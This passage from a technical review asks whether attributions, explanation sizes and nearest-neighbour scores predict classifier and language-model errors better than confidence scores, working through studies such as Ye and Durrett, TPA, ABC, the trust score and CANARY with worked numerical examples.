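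The adversarial set also puts the controls at a disadvantage. Ye and Durrett removed the unmodified questions, so every passage has a distractor, and it is hard to tell from word counts which questions the model got wrong. Confidence barely helps either, with an area of 70.9, only 2.9 points better than a random ranking.

However, the 6.5-point gain over Ye and Durrett's control could disappear if the control had one more feature of the input and answer, namely where in the passage the answer came from. The distractor is always the last sentence, so any answer copied from that sentence is wrong. Suppose that such answers have an F1 of zero and account for the whole fall in F1, from 92.2 on SQuAD to 68.0 here. They would then make up about 26% of all answers. A rule that ranked them last, and the others at random, would score about 89, more than the 83.9 achieved with LIME. This calculation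 is rough, but 500 labelled examples would be plenty for a forest to learn such a rule.

### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

In a second experiment, an error predictor couldn't have learned that rule in most cases. Ye and Durrett trained it on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one other collection, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a collection it had never seen. This setting, called selective question answering, resembles a deployed system that receives both familiar and unexpected kinds of questions.

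| Seen in training, with SQuAD | New in the test, with SQuAD | Maximum probability | Control | Control plus LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| SQuAD-Adversarial | HotpotQA | 87.5 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | 85.0 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 87.6 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD-Adversarial | 85.0 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 88.7 | 91.8 | 92.3 |

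LIME improved on the control in all six cases, and also in the three where training and testing used the same mixture. The largest gains, 5.6 and 6.6 points, were on distractors absent from the error predictor's training data. These results are the best evidence in the paper that attributions contain information that a simple description of the input lacks.

However, a predictor can do well on this test just by recognising which passages contain a distractor, because the base model is much more accurate on SQuAD than on the adversarial questions. Simply ranking all the SQuAD questions above all the adversarial ones would give an area of about 88 or 89. Some of LIME's gain may therefore come from detecting unusual passages rather than wrong answers. In line with this, a LIME-based predictor trained only on TriviaQA did worse than maximum probability on the adversarial questions alone. Detecting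 unusual passages is still useful for deciding which answers to trust.

### Objections to the experiment

Every test includes new kinds of data, and none uses ordinary SQuAD questions alone. The work on grouping loss described earlier found little hidden variation in accuracy on familiar data, so the gain may well be smaller there. The mixed tests provide only partial evidence on this, because half of their questions are unfamiliar.

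Ye and Durrett chose the properties by hand. This is unlikely to have favoured their method, because the control uses the same properties, the tags are standard grammatical categories, and the forest learned which properties matter. Other properties could give a larger or smaller gain.

The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. LIME needs 2,048 runs of the model for each question, or about 512 for the shorter inputs of QNLI and MRPC, whereas the agreement scores described earlier need eight or ten. Ye and Durrett acknowledge the problem and suggest that the method suits users who pay for access to a model rather than for each query. *RePPL* (2025), a method for detecting false statements in language-model answers, rejects both perturbation and gradient-based methods as too computationally demanding for real-time use. It instead uses the model's attention weights, which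 show how strongly each word draws on the others.

Those runs also provide their own confidence score, since they show how well the prediction holds up when words are masked. A control given only the average probability over the masked copies would test whether it matters which words receive the attribution. The paper's baselines don't include this control.

Someone with access to the model's weights could instead use the 500 labelled examples to fine-tune it. Ye and Durrett did this with the question-answering model and ranked its new answers by maximum probability, which gave areas of 92.7 on SQuAD-Adversarial, 77.6 on TriviaQA and 82.5 on HotpotQA. LIME was better only on TriviaQA, by 1.1 points. Fine-tuning improves the answers as well as their ranking, so this comparison tests which use of the labels works better and does not measure the value of explanations.

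The paper doesn't estimate I(E;Z|C) in bits, and the area under a coverage–F1 curve can't be converted into such an estimate. The design would allow one if someone calibrated the outputs of the control and the full predictor and compared their log loss on the test questions.

### Building attributions into the confidence score

Attributions can also affect the confidence score during training, so users need no second model. In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) assumed that a model should be confident only when some words strongly indicate a class. They computed attributions from attention weights and their gradients, and normalised them to add up to one. The length ‖a‖ of the resulting vector is largest when a single word dominates and smallest when all words count equally. They gave each training example a strength t = ‖a‖ × c, where c is the model's highest class probability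 for that example.

The training loss then includes a penalty for every pair in a batch in which example i is wrong, example j is right and the wrong one is stronger:

penalty = [max(0, t_i − t_j)]²

For example, if a wrong prediction has ‖a‖ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, its strength is 0.45. If a correct prediction has ‖a‖ = 0.4 and c = 0.8, its strength is 0.32, so the penalty is 0.13², or about 0.017. The model can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence in the wrong prediction or by spreading the attributions more evenly.

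The table gives the calibration error of the language model BERT in percentage points. Only the first three datasets match the training data.

| Test data | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Ordinary, after temperature scaling | With the penalty, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 2.71 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
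| SWAG (common sense) | 2.49 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| MNLI (inference) | 7.09 | 2.65 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| TPPDB (paraphrases) | 8.51 | 7.77 | 7.15 | 1.59 |
| HellaSWAG (common sense) | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The results for RoBERTa were similar, except that on QQP the error after temperature scaling rose from 0.88 to 1.16.

These results measure calibration, not discrimination, and they don't isolate how much the attributions contribute to the improvement. Because t includes the confidence itself, the same penalty without ‖a‖ would also lower confidence in wrong predictions, but the main results don't include that version. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with Ye and Durrett's because generating the attributions would have taken too much computation.

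If such training did improve discrimination, the confidence score would include some of the information that the explanation had provided. An error predictor that used attributions would then improve less on the confidence score.

### Larger language models

RoBERTa and BERT are small by current standards, and they pick an answer from a passage or a list of classes rather than writing one. It is hard to find studies from 2025 and 2026 that test attributions on newer language models against a proper confidence baseline. Most related work is on detecting hallucinations, and researchers usually compare their detectors with other detectors.

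*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to Ye and Durrett's method. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved by a search. It counts a response as a hallucination if anything in it is inconsistent with those documents. This label differs from the error indicator Z because a statement can contradict a document and still be true.

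Lu and colleagues split the probability of each token between parts of the network. They compute the token's probability from the network's internal state before and after each part, as if that state were the final one, and credit the part with the change. Suppose the probability is 0.02 at the start, 0.30 after the attention layers, 0.65 after the feed-forward layers and 0.80 after a final normalisation. The starting state is then credited with 0.02, the attention layers with 0.28, the feed-forward layers with 0.35 and the normalisation with 0.15. In a real network the two kinds of layer alternate, so the changes are added up for each kind. They also divide the attention credit between the user's question, the retrieved documents, the response so far and the current token, which brings the number of sources to seven. Averaging each source's credit within each of 18 parts of speech gives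 126 features for an ensemble of decision trees.

On RAGTruth, a collection of labelled responses, they report these AUROCs:

| Model that wrote the responses | Semantic entropy probe | Attention-head sizes (Novo) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.714 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.700 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.842 | 0.910 |
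| Qwen3 8B | – | 0.792 | 0.824 |

The semantic entropy probe is the nearest thing here to a confidence score, as it estimates from internal activations how much the meaning would vary between repeated answers. The attributions did clearly better, but this compares each method alone. It doesn't show what the attributions would add to the probe. (On a second dataset, Dolly, one of the printed AUROCs is negative, which is impossible, so the RAGTruth results are safer to use.)

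The seven credits add up to the token's probability by construction. This makes it harder to measure what the credits add beyond confidence, because the detector can recover the average token probability for nouns, numerals and every other category. The main comparisons include no detector that receives only those averages. Lu and colleagues present the property as an advantage, because the detector automatically includes the signal from low-confidence tokens.

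Grouping by part of speech raises a similar problem. It improved the detector's F1 on RAGTruth by 1.8 to 4.6 points over averaging across all tokens. But a response without numerals needs a default value for its numeral features, so the features also encode what kinds of words the response contains. Responses with many numbers may have more to get wrong. Ye and Durrett's input-only control would detect this, but *TPA*'s main results include no equivalent.

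The patterns also varied between models. The detector treated a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals as a sign of hallucination in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but as a sign of accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter version. This kind of error predictor therefore needs new labelled data for each model. It also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems. Computing the attributions took about 20 seconds per response on a data-centre processor.

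*HalluSAE* (2026) uses attribution to choose which of a model's internal features to give a detector. It scores each feature by how much it favours the wrong token over the right one and keeps the top 100. On data unlike the training data, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with an average of 0.623 for randomly chosen features. This shows that the selection matters, but not whether the detector beats the model's own probabilities or adds information to them.

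Other detectors use attention weights, which show which tokens a model reads but not necessarily what changed its output. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) finds false passages in responses from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and reports a large improvement over an earlier attention-based method. Its method needs training data in which people have marked each false passage. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces contributions backwards through the network from each generated token to the source tokens, which is closer to a true attribution.

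*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) has a more suitable target and baseline. A logistic regression predicts whether the final answer is wrong. The baseline uses output features, which are the average and maximum entropy of the output and the probability of the whole sequence. The attention features measure how widely the model's attention spreads over the text and how much it varies between layers. The protocol includes a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC between the attention features and the output features. To measure added information, it would have to compare both sets together with the output features alone, and include the question's length and wording as features on both sides of the comparison.

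## Attributions as error predictors for image and tabular classifiers

An attribution could expose a wrong prediction about an image or a table row if it shows that the prediction depends on unusually many parts of the input, if the prediction changes as soon as someone alters the most important parts, or if the attribution resembles those of earlier mistakes. Published tests mostly compare attributions with confidence scores as alternative error predictors, and rarely measure what attributions add to those scores.

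### Explanation size

Wu and colleagues find their verified explanations, the minimal sets of features that fix a prediction, in four steps. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, these are:

1. For each pixel, calculate how far the score of the predicted class could fall if that pixel's brightness changed by up to 5% of the full range.
2. Sort the pixels from the smallest possible fall to the largest.
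3. In this order, add each pixel to a pool of irrelevant pixels, and have a verification program check whether any combination of 5% changes to the pool could alter the predicted class.
4. If none could, leave the pixel in the pool. Otherwise, move it to the explanation.

Predictions close to a decision boundary need larger explanations, and wrong predictions tend to lie closer to one. However, low-confidence predictions also need larger explanations. In an invented two-class linear model with 784 pixels, each weighted 0.1 or −0.1, changing one pixel by 0.05 lowers the raw score by at most 0.005. If the raw score is 3 (a confidence of 0.95), 600 pixels can change together without changing the predicted class, which leaves 184 in the explanation. If the raw score is 2 (a confidence of 0.88), 400 can change and the explanation has 384. Explanation size in this model follows from confidence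 and adds no information. In a neural network, a pixel's effect varies from image to image, so two images with the same confidence can have explanations of different sizes. Any information beyond confidence has to come from that variation.

A small fully connected network classified 93.76% of MNIST digits correctly. Its explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, over 300 images of each. These averages leave out images with an empty explanation, meaning that no 5% change alters the prediction. Wu and colleagues had trained a second network to resist adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Explanations were empty for 52.3% of its correct predictions but only 2% of its wrong ones. Given its 7% error rate, about 0.3% of its predictions with an empty explanation would be wrong, against 14% of the rest. Predictions that robust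 probably also had high confidence, so this is not yet evidence that explanations add information beyond confidence scores.

A size threshold may not carry over to other data. On adversarial images, explanations for even the first network's correct predictions averaged 466 pixels, more than those for its wrong predictions on ordinary images. Explanation size also depends on the order in which the search goes through the pixels. For one traffic-sign network, changing only that order cut the average from 569 pixels to 356.

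Wu and colleagues tested error detection on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions from MNIST and the same number from GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They drew ROC curves for maximum confidence alone and for explanation size alone, and describe size as competitive on both datasets. They then gave both measures to several classifiers, training on 700 images and testing on 300. A nearest-neighbour classifier separated correct from wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, and a support vector machine reached 83% and 75%. With 300 test images, the margin of error is four or five percentage points, so the two classifiers performed about equally well.

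These classifiers used the confidence score, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy without explanation size, so how much the size contributed is unknown. None of the comparisons included the raw pixels.

### What the half-and-half split does

Half the predictions in this test were wrong, while the fully connected digit network is wrong 6.24% of the time. The table assumes a detector that is right on 82% of wrong predictions and 82% of correct ones, whatever the mix:

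| | Test sample | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that are wrong | 50% | 6.24% |
| Errors caught | 82% | 82% |
| Flags that are real errors | 82% | 23% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 50% | 94% |
| Information in the flag | 0.320 bits | 0.080 bits |

In normal use, more than three in four flags would be false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. The 0.080 bits also cover confidence and size together, so the part due to size is even smaller. The AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of correct and incorrect predictions, so the ROC curves are the more reliable part of the experiment.

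An error detector that used the raw pixels would have been a hard baseline to beat. The MNIST errors presumably came from the fully connected network, which misclassifies about 624 of the 10,000 test digits, since the convolutional network in the paper misclassifies only about 371. The classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel used in 2016 misclassified about 170. Suppose a detector flags every digit on which that classifier and the fully connected network disagree. In the worst case, all 170 errors are among the 624 and have the same wrong labels. The detector then still catches 454 errors with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 86% on a sample split evenly between errors and correct predictions. Any other arrangement gives a higher accuracy.

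This comparison is a little unfair, because anyone with the better classifier would use it instead of the weaker one. But it shows that a detector can exceed 82% on these digits without using any explanation.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, extend the method to small transformers and move the misclassification test to an appendix. An explanation took 28 seconds on average for the fully connected digit network and 251 seconds for a convolutional traffic-sign network, while the confidence score takes only one run of the model. They acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to large current models.

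### Stability when important features change

Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), start from the observation that wrong answers often depend on a few features with very high attributions. In their example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, even after they mask the most important 0.2% or 4% of the picture. When they add a patch designed to make the network answer "banana", it does, but masking the most important pixels often changes the answer back to "yawl".

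Their attribution-based confidence, or ABC, turns this into a number between 0 and 1. A program makes many copies of the image and resets some pixels to a baseline, such as black, choosing pixel j with probability

P_j = |A_j / x_j| / (|A_1 / x_1| + … + |A_n / x_n|)

where x_j is the pixel's value and A_j its attribution. ABC is the share of copies on which the prediction stays the same. If it holds on 92 of 100 copies, ABC is 0.92.

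The ratio A_j / x_j approximates how sensitive the output is to pixel j. If two pixels both have an attribution of 0.2 but have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the program picks the dimmer one four times as often. Yet blacking out either pixel lowers the output by the same amount under the linear approximation that Jha and colleagues use to justify the ratio.

Accuracy and ABC fell together as MNIST digits were rotated by up to 50 degrees. About 70% of ordinary digits had an ABC score above 0.85, compared with 19% of unfamiliar images from FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 26% from notMNIST (letters in varied typefaces). ABC was also low for most adversarial images, which were made with several kinds of attack.

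These are differences between groups of images, but an error predictor has to distinguish errors from correct predictions within a group. A score that depended only on the rotation angle would also fall as accuracy fell, but it would give every digit rotated by 40 degrees the same value. The scores for ordinary digits are also discouraging, because 30% were 0.85 or less. If the model misclassified 2% of ordinary digits, at most one in fifteen of those low scores could belong to an error.

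Jha and colleagues compared ABC with confidence only once, in a plot of ABC beside a recalibrated confidence score for digits rotated by 50 degrees. They did not combine the two scores, include raw image features or report an AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, so they did not measure how much information ABC adds to confidence. As with LIME's masked copies, a proper test would also need a control that resets randomly chosen pixels, to show whether the attributions matter.

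According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), ABC has the practical advantage of needing no new calibration when developers retrain the model. The paper also expresses doubt that ABC detects unfamiliar inputs in every application, and suggests that a system would probably need a separate check for them.

### Learning which heat maps accompany errors

A detector can also learn from past mistakes to recognize suspicious attributions. For images, a second network might take the whole heat map as input, or a simpler classifier might use a few measurements from it, such as the share of the heat outside the lungs. The developer needs labelled errors but doesn't need to know why they happen.

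An error predictor must use the heat map for the class that the model predicted, because the true class is unknown when the model is in use. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses heat maps for an object's true class and true location to study the failures of object detectors. Such maps help a developer investigate a known failure, but training an error predictor on them would leak information about the true class into its inputs. In a classifier, the maps for the true and predicted classes are identical whenever the prediction is right, so any difference between them reveals an error.

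Even a correctly computed heat map often shows the object's outline. A network given the heat map may detect errors just by identifying the object and comparing it with the predicted class. The input-only control for a heat-map detector should therefore be a similarly sized network that receives the image and the predicted class.

### SHAP values and the columns of a table

The equivalent detector for tabular data receives the confidence score and the SHAP value of every column. It could learn, for example, that a loan model is often wrong when the applicant's postcode counts for more than their income.

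The raw inputs matter most for tabular classifiers, because a row with eleven columns can go straight into an ensemble of decision trees. A detector that receives raw pixels must first learn to extract visual features, which takes many labelled errors, and a heat map might greatly reduce the number it needs.

SHAP values are also functions of those same columns. In a linear model with independent columns, the value for column j is

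φ_j = w_j (x_j − average of x_j)

If the weight on age is 0.05 and the average age is 54, a patient aged 64 has a SHAP value of 0.5 for age. The 0.5 adds no information for an error predictor that already has the patient's age. In more complicated models, a column's SHAP value can also depend on the other columns, but the row and the model still determine it, so the data-processing limit applies.

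A simple error predictor may still benefit. Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no columns, coded as +1 and −1, and its raw score includes twice their product. SHAP splits this term equally, so each column's SHAP value is +1 when the two columns match and −1 when they differ. Other columns can cancel the effect on the raw score, so consider predictions that all have the same confidence, with the four combinations equally common. If 30% of predictions are wrong when the columns match and 10% when they differ, the possible gains over confidence alone are:

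| The error predictor receives | Logistic regression | Two-level decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and columns | 0 bits | 0.047 bits |
| Confidence and SHAP values | 0.047 bits | 0.047 bits |
| Confidence, columns and SHAP values | 0.047 bits | 0.047 bits |

Logistic regression gives each column a single weight, so it finds the pattern only when given the SHAP values, which already multiply the columns together. The decision tree finds the pattern with or without them. A study that only added SHAP values to a confidence score would report a gain of 0.047 bits with both predictors, even though the tree didn't need the SHAP values. The SHAP values can be credited with an improvement only if the last row beats the first.

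### A detector that explains only after flagging

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (2025), describe SafetyCage, a framework that first flags doubtful predictions and then, as a separate step, gives the user more information about them. In one example, a tree ensemble predicted heart disease with 85% accuracy from a table of 918 patients with eleven columns. The detector for this example, DOCTOR, estimates the odds of an error from the class probabilities, so with two classes it can use only the confidence score and the predicted class.

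DOCTOR flagged 30 patients, 13% of the test set, and correctly judged whether the classifier had made an error for 87% of test patients. Flagging no one would have been correct for 85%. The correlation between flags and errors (the Matthews coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector) was 0.45. These figures imply that about 17 of the 30 flags marked real errors and that the detector missed about as many. The coefficient was 0.48 for a digit classifier, using a detector based on hidden activations, and 0.38 for film reviews, using maximum softmax probability.

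The additional information could itself serve as explanation features. For one misclassified heart patient, an outlier test that used only the data columns, without SHAP or any other attribution, found that the patient's age was extreme. A program wrote ten paraphrases of a film review that the model had wrongly classified as positive, and the model classified seven of them as negative.

Johnsen and colleagues present these cases as illustrations. They did not measure how often paraphrases also change correct predictions with the same confidence, so the cases don't show whether instability under paraphrasing adds information. Their framework flags predictions using only confidence or hidden activations, and the detector does not use the results of the extra checks.

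The test set of about 230 patients was too small to settle the question anyway. By the earlier rule of thumb, an added feature would need to contribute about 0.05 bits, or 8% of the total uncertainty about which predictions were wrong, for the interval to have an even chance of excluding zero.

### Attributions computed from miscalibrated outputs

LIME and many versions of SHAP run the model on inputs with some features masked, where its probabilities may be much less reliable than on ordinary inputs. Suppose masking part of an X-ray lowers a classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.90, so that part gets credit for 0.05. If the original 0.95 was accurate but only 60% of masked images with a confidence of 0.90 belong to the predicted class, the credit should have been 0.35.

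Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured this problem and proposed a correction called ReCalX. ReCalX extends temperature scaling by fitting a separate constant for each range of masking, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the features, instead of a single one on unmasked inputs. The figures below are the largest calibration errors at any level of masking, where 0 is perfect:

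| Model and data | No correction | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple neural network, credit table | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling made two of these three models worse on masked inputs, so recalibrating the confidence score in the usual way may also distort the attributions.

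The correction also improved the attributions by other measures. On a table of electricity data, retraining the model without the three highest-ranked columns raised its loss by 24% with the original SHAP rankings and 33% with the corrected ones. The corrected explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly. The theorem about individual explanations is much weaker evidence. At 95% certainty, its bound on the average squared error per feature is at least 4.9, but SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed 4.

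Decker and colleagues did not test error prediction, and better attributions needn't predict errors better. ReCalX computes attributions differently but from the same input and model, so it can't raise the upper limit on the information they add. It might make that information easier to use, but it might also remove a useful signal if overconfidence on masked inputs is more common where the model is wrong. Comparing attributions with and without ReCalX in the same error predictor would show whether it helps, provided that the baseline includes both the original and the recalibrated confidence. Otherwise, a gain from recalibration could be mistaken for a gain from the attributions, because SHAP values computed with ReCalX reveal the recalibrated score.

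## Nearest neighbours and training examples as reliability scores

The training examples closest to a new case can expose an error if they are all far away, which means the model was trained on nothing similar, or if their labels disagree with the prediction. Softmax confidence can be high in both situations. Suppose a two-class model uses a single measurement x, with raw scores of 2x and 0, and all its training data lie between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. At x = 10 it is above 0.99999, although the nearest training case is at least 8 units away.

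Low confidence is also hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) point out in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that a network may give two classes equal probabilities because the input is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Neighbours can distinguish these two cases, but this helps to predict errors only if the cases have different error rates.

The training set is the same for every test case, so finding neighbours is a computation on the input, and the data-processing limit applies. A limited error predictor may still gain a lot. It may have only a few hundred labelled outcomes to learn from, and a neighbour search gives it the labels of the whole training set. (This is a different use of neighbours from the estimators of mutual information mentioned earlier.)

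### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare a case's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Their trust score takes four steps:

1. For each training example, measure the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class.
2. In each class, discard a chosen fraction of the examples, starting with those where this distance is largest. These are likely to be outliers.
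3. For a new case, find the distance to the nearest remaining example of each class.
4. Divide the smallest distance to any other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a model labels an X-ray "pneumonia". The nearest remaining pneumonia image is 2.0 units away and the nearest "no pneumonia" image is 3.0 units away, so the trust score is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5. If the model had answered "no pneumonia", the score would be 2.0 / 3.0, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier would choose a different class.

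Without the filter, one bad label could reverse the result. If a pneumonia image mislabelled as "no pneumonia" lay 1.0 unit from the new X-ray, the score would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Such an image probably lies far from the genuine "no pneumonia" images, so step 2 would tend to remove it.

The trust score measures disagreement but not isolation, since distances of 30 and 20 also give 1.5. Jiang and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under some assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a low enough score means that the model disagrees with the best possible classifier. They note that this result doesn't guarantee that the score predicts errors. Where classes overlap, even the best classifier is often wrong.

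They tested the score on five small datasets with three kinds of model, checking what share of the most suspicious predictions were errors. The trust score consistently did better than the model's own confidence, and it also beat a similar ratio that ignores the predicted class. Its lead shrank on a set of handwritten digits as they trained the network longer and accuracy rose.

For larger image collections, they measured distances between the network's internal representations. With these distances, the trust score improved little or not at all on confidence, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Taking the representations from a different layer made little difference.

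All these tests replaced confidence with the trust score. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the shrinking lead means the trust score provides less information beyond confidence as a model improves. That is plausible, but they didn't combine the two scores to check.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel look for neighbours at every layer of a network. For each possible class, they count the neighbours whose labels differ from it. They then compare this count with the counts for a held-out calibration set of ordinary cases with known labels.

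Suppose the search finds ten neighbours at each of three layers, and 9 of the 30 are not labelled "panda". If 12 of 200 calibration cases had at least 9 neighbours that disagreed with their true label, "panda" gets 6%. The method predicts the class with the highest percentage and calls that percentage its credibility. It defines confidence as one minus the runner-up's percentage. If no calibration case had as many disagreeing neighbours as the runner-up, the prediction has 100% confidence but only 6% credibility. The training data then support "panda" better than any other class, but only barely support it.

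Papernot and McDaniel tested images that they had transformed geometrically or that belonged to classes missing from the training data. Credibility was below 10% on these images, while an ordinary network's softmax confidence was 20–50%. These percentages are on different scales, because credibility is a rank among ordinary cases. Only about one ordinary case in ten can have credibility below 10%, whereas a softmax score of 30% may be rare or common. Also, every prediction is wrong for images from missing classes, so there are no correct predictions to compare with the errors. The comparison shows that credibility can detect unfamiliar inputs, but not that it separates errors from correct predictions with the same confidence.

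### Adding neighbours to the confidence score

Later methods differ in whether they keep the model's probabilities. According to *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on choosing which test inputs to label, DATIS replaces them with an uncertainty estimate based only on the true labels of nearby training examples. The same paper describes Nearest Neighbor Smoothing, which keeps the probabilities but mixes the model's prediction for an input with its predictions for similar test inputs, without using the neighbours' labels.

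Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, came closer to a nested comparison. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds a case's nearest training examples in every class and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). A small neural network receives these similarities and the model's full vector of class probabilities, and estimates the probability that the predicted class is right. These are some of the AUROCs on tabular data:

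| Data | Model | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letter recognition | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Credit-card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Credit-card default | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
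| Credit-card default | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

On the credit-card data, the trust score was clearly worse than confidence for all three models, but combining neighbours and probabilities gave the best result each time.

The confidence column is too weak a baseline for measuring what the neighbours add, because NeighborAgg also uses the full probability vector and extra training. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a version with the probabilities alone. The full version beat it on all seven tabular datasets in their main comparison, so the neighbours improved the ranking of errors beyond what the probabilities achieved. They don't report the gain in bits, and neither version received the raw input columns, so the comparison doesn't control for how well the inputs alone would predict errors.

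On images, the gain over raw confidence varied by dataset. AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.964 on MNIST but only from 0.913 to 0.915 on FashionMNIST. The MNIST baseline was weak, since Hendrycks and Gimpel had reached 0.97 with softmax confidence alone in 2016.

### Neighbours as a second model

On letter recognition, the trust score beat confidence by 0.105 for logistic regression but lost by 0.029 for the random forest. Xiong and colleagues measured distances between the raw columns for tabular data, so the distances were the same for both models. Logistic regression can only separate letters with flat boundaries, while a nearest-neighbour classifier can use curved ones. The trust score probably caught many of logistic regression's errors because nearest neighbours are better at recognising letters.

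The same confound arises when the neighbours come from another encoder, a separate network that turns images or text into lists of numbers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.8, and 200 are wrong. A stronger encoder's nearest neighbours indicate the right class in 950 cases, the same wrong class as the model in 30, and a wrong class in 20 cases where the model is right.

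| Neighbours' suggestion | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the prediction | 190 | 170 | 89% |
| Matches the prediction | 810 | 30 | 4% |

Disagreement with the neighbours adds 0.445 bits, more than three times as much as the flag in the earlier 1,000-prediction example. But a user who had this encoder could raise accuracy from 80% to 95% by using its answers instead. Almost any classifier built on the encoder would detect the same errors without showing anyone a training example.

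A fair baseline therefore includes the second model's output as well as the first model's confidence. For example, a researcher could train a linear classifier on the second encoder's features and give its class probabilities to both error predictors. If the neighbours still improve the forecasts, the gain comes from the neighbour search rather than the extra encoder. Otherwise, the improvement comes from the encoder, though neighbours may still be a convenient way to use it.

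### Neighbours in the model's own last layer

Finding neighbours in the model's own features avoids a second encoder. But the softmax score is computed from the last layer's features, so neighbours in that layer carry much of the same information as the score.

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) measures the distance from a prediction's probability vector to the average vector for each class. These distances are computed from the full vector, so they can add information to the largest probability but not to the vector itself.

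Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured this overlap on ImageNet by comparing distances to training images of the predicted class with distances to training images in general. Using the predicted class raised the AUROC of the distance score by 5.6 percentage points. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance score with softmax confidence, because confidence already contained most of the information that the predicted class added.

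Their own method, CANARY, is meant to isolate the rest. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, on the theory that softmax already uses these to separate classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the confidence score into percentiles and adds their logarithms, using a single weight tuned on ordinary images.

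The table gives average AUROCs over 77 sets of altered or unusual images, such as blurred photographs and drawings:

| Network | Confidence | Trust score | Deep kNN | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.4939 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.5251 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.6837 | 0.8406 |

(This deep kNN is a later method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, not Papernot and McDaniel's.)

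Deep kNN, which measures how far an image is from the training data, was no better than chance for ViT-B/16. Distance alone can therefore be useless for separating errors from correct predictions, even on unusual images. The trust score was much better but still worse than confidence.

CANARY supplements confidence instead of replacing it. The gains were small, from 0.001 to 0.009, but consistent. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat confidence on AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test set, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

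The gains were larger where the confidence score was weaker, as Jiang and colleagues also found. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of the same network with different fine-tuning. The version with the weaker confidence score gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08. They conclude that the quality of the confidence score drives the gain. But fine-tuning also changes the features from which CANARY computes distances, so comparing only two versions can't show which change was responsible.

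Part of this small gain may come from information about the predicted class, which the largest probability doesn't include. Shin and Kim found that classes whose images were more spread out in the remaining directions tended to have higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. A long distance may therefore partly indicate that the model predicted a difficult class. A baseline that included the predicted class would test this.

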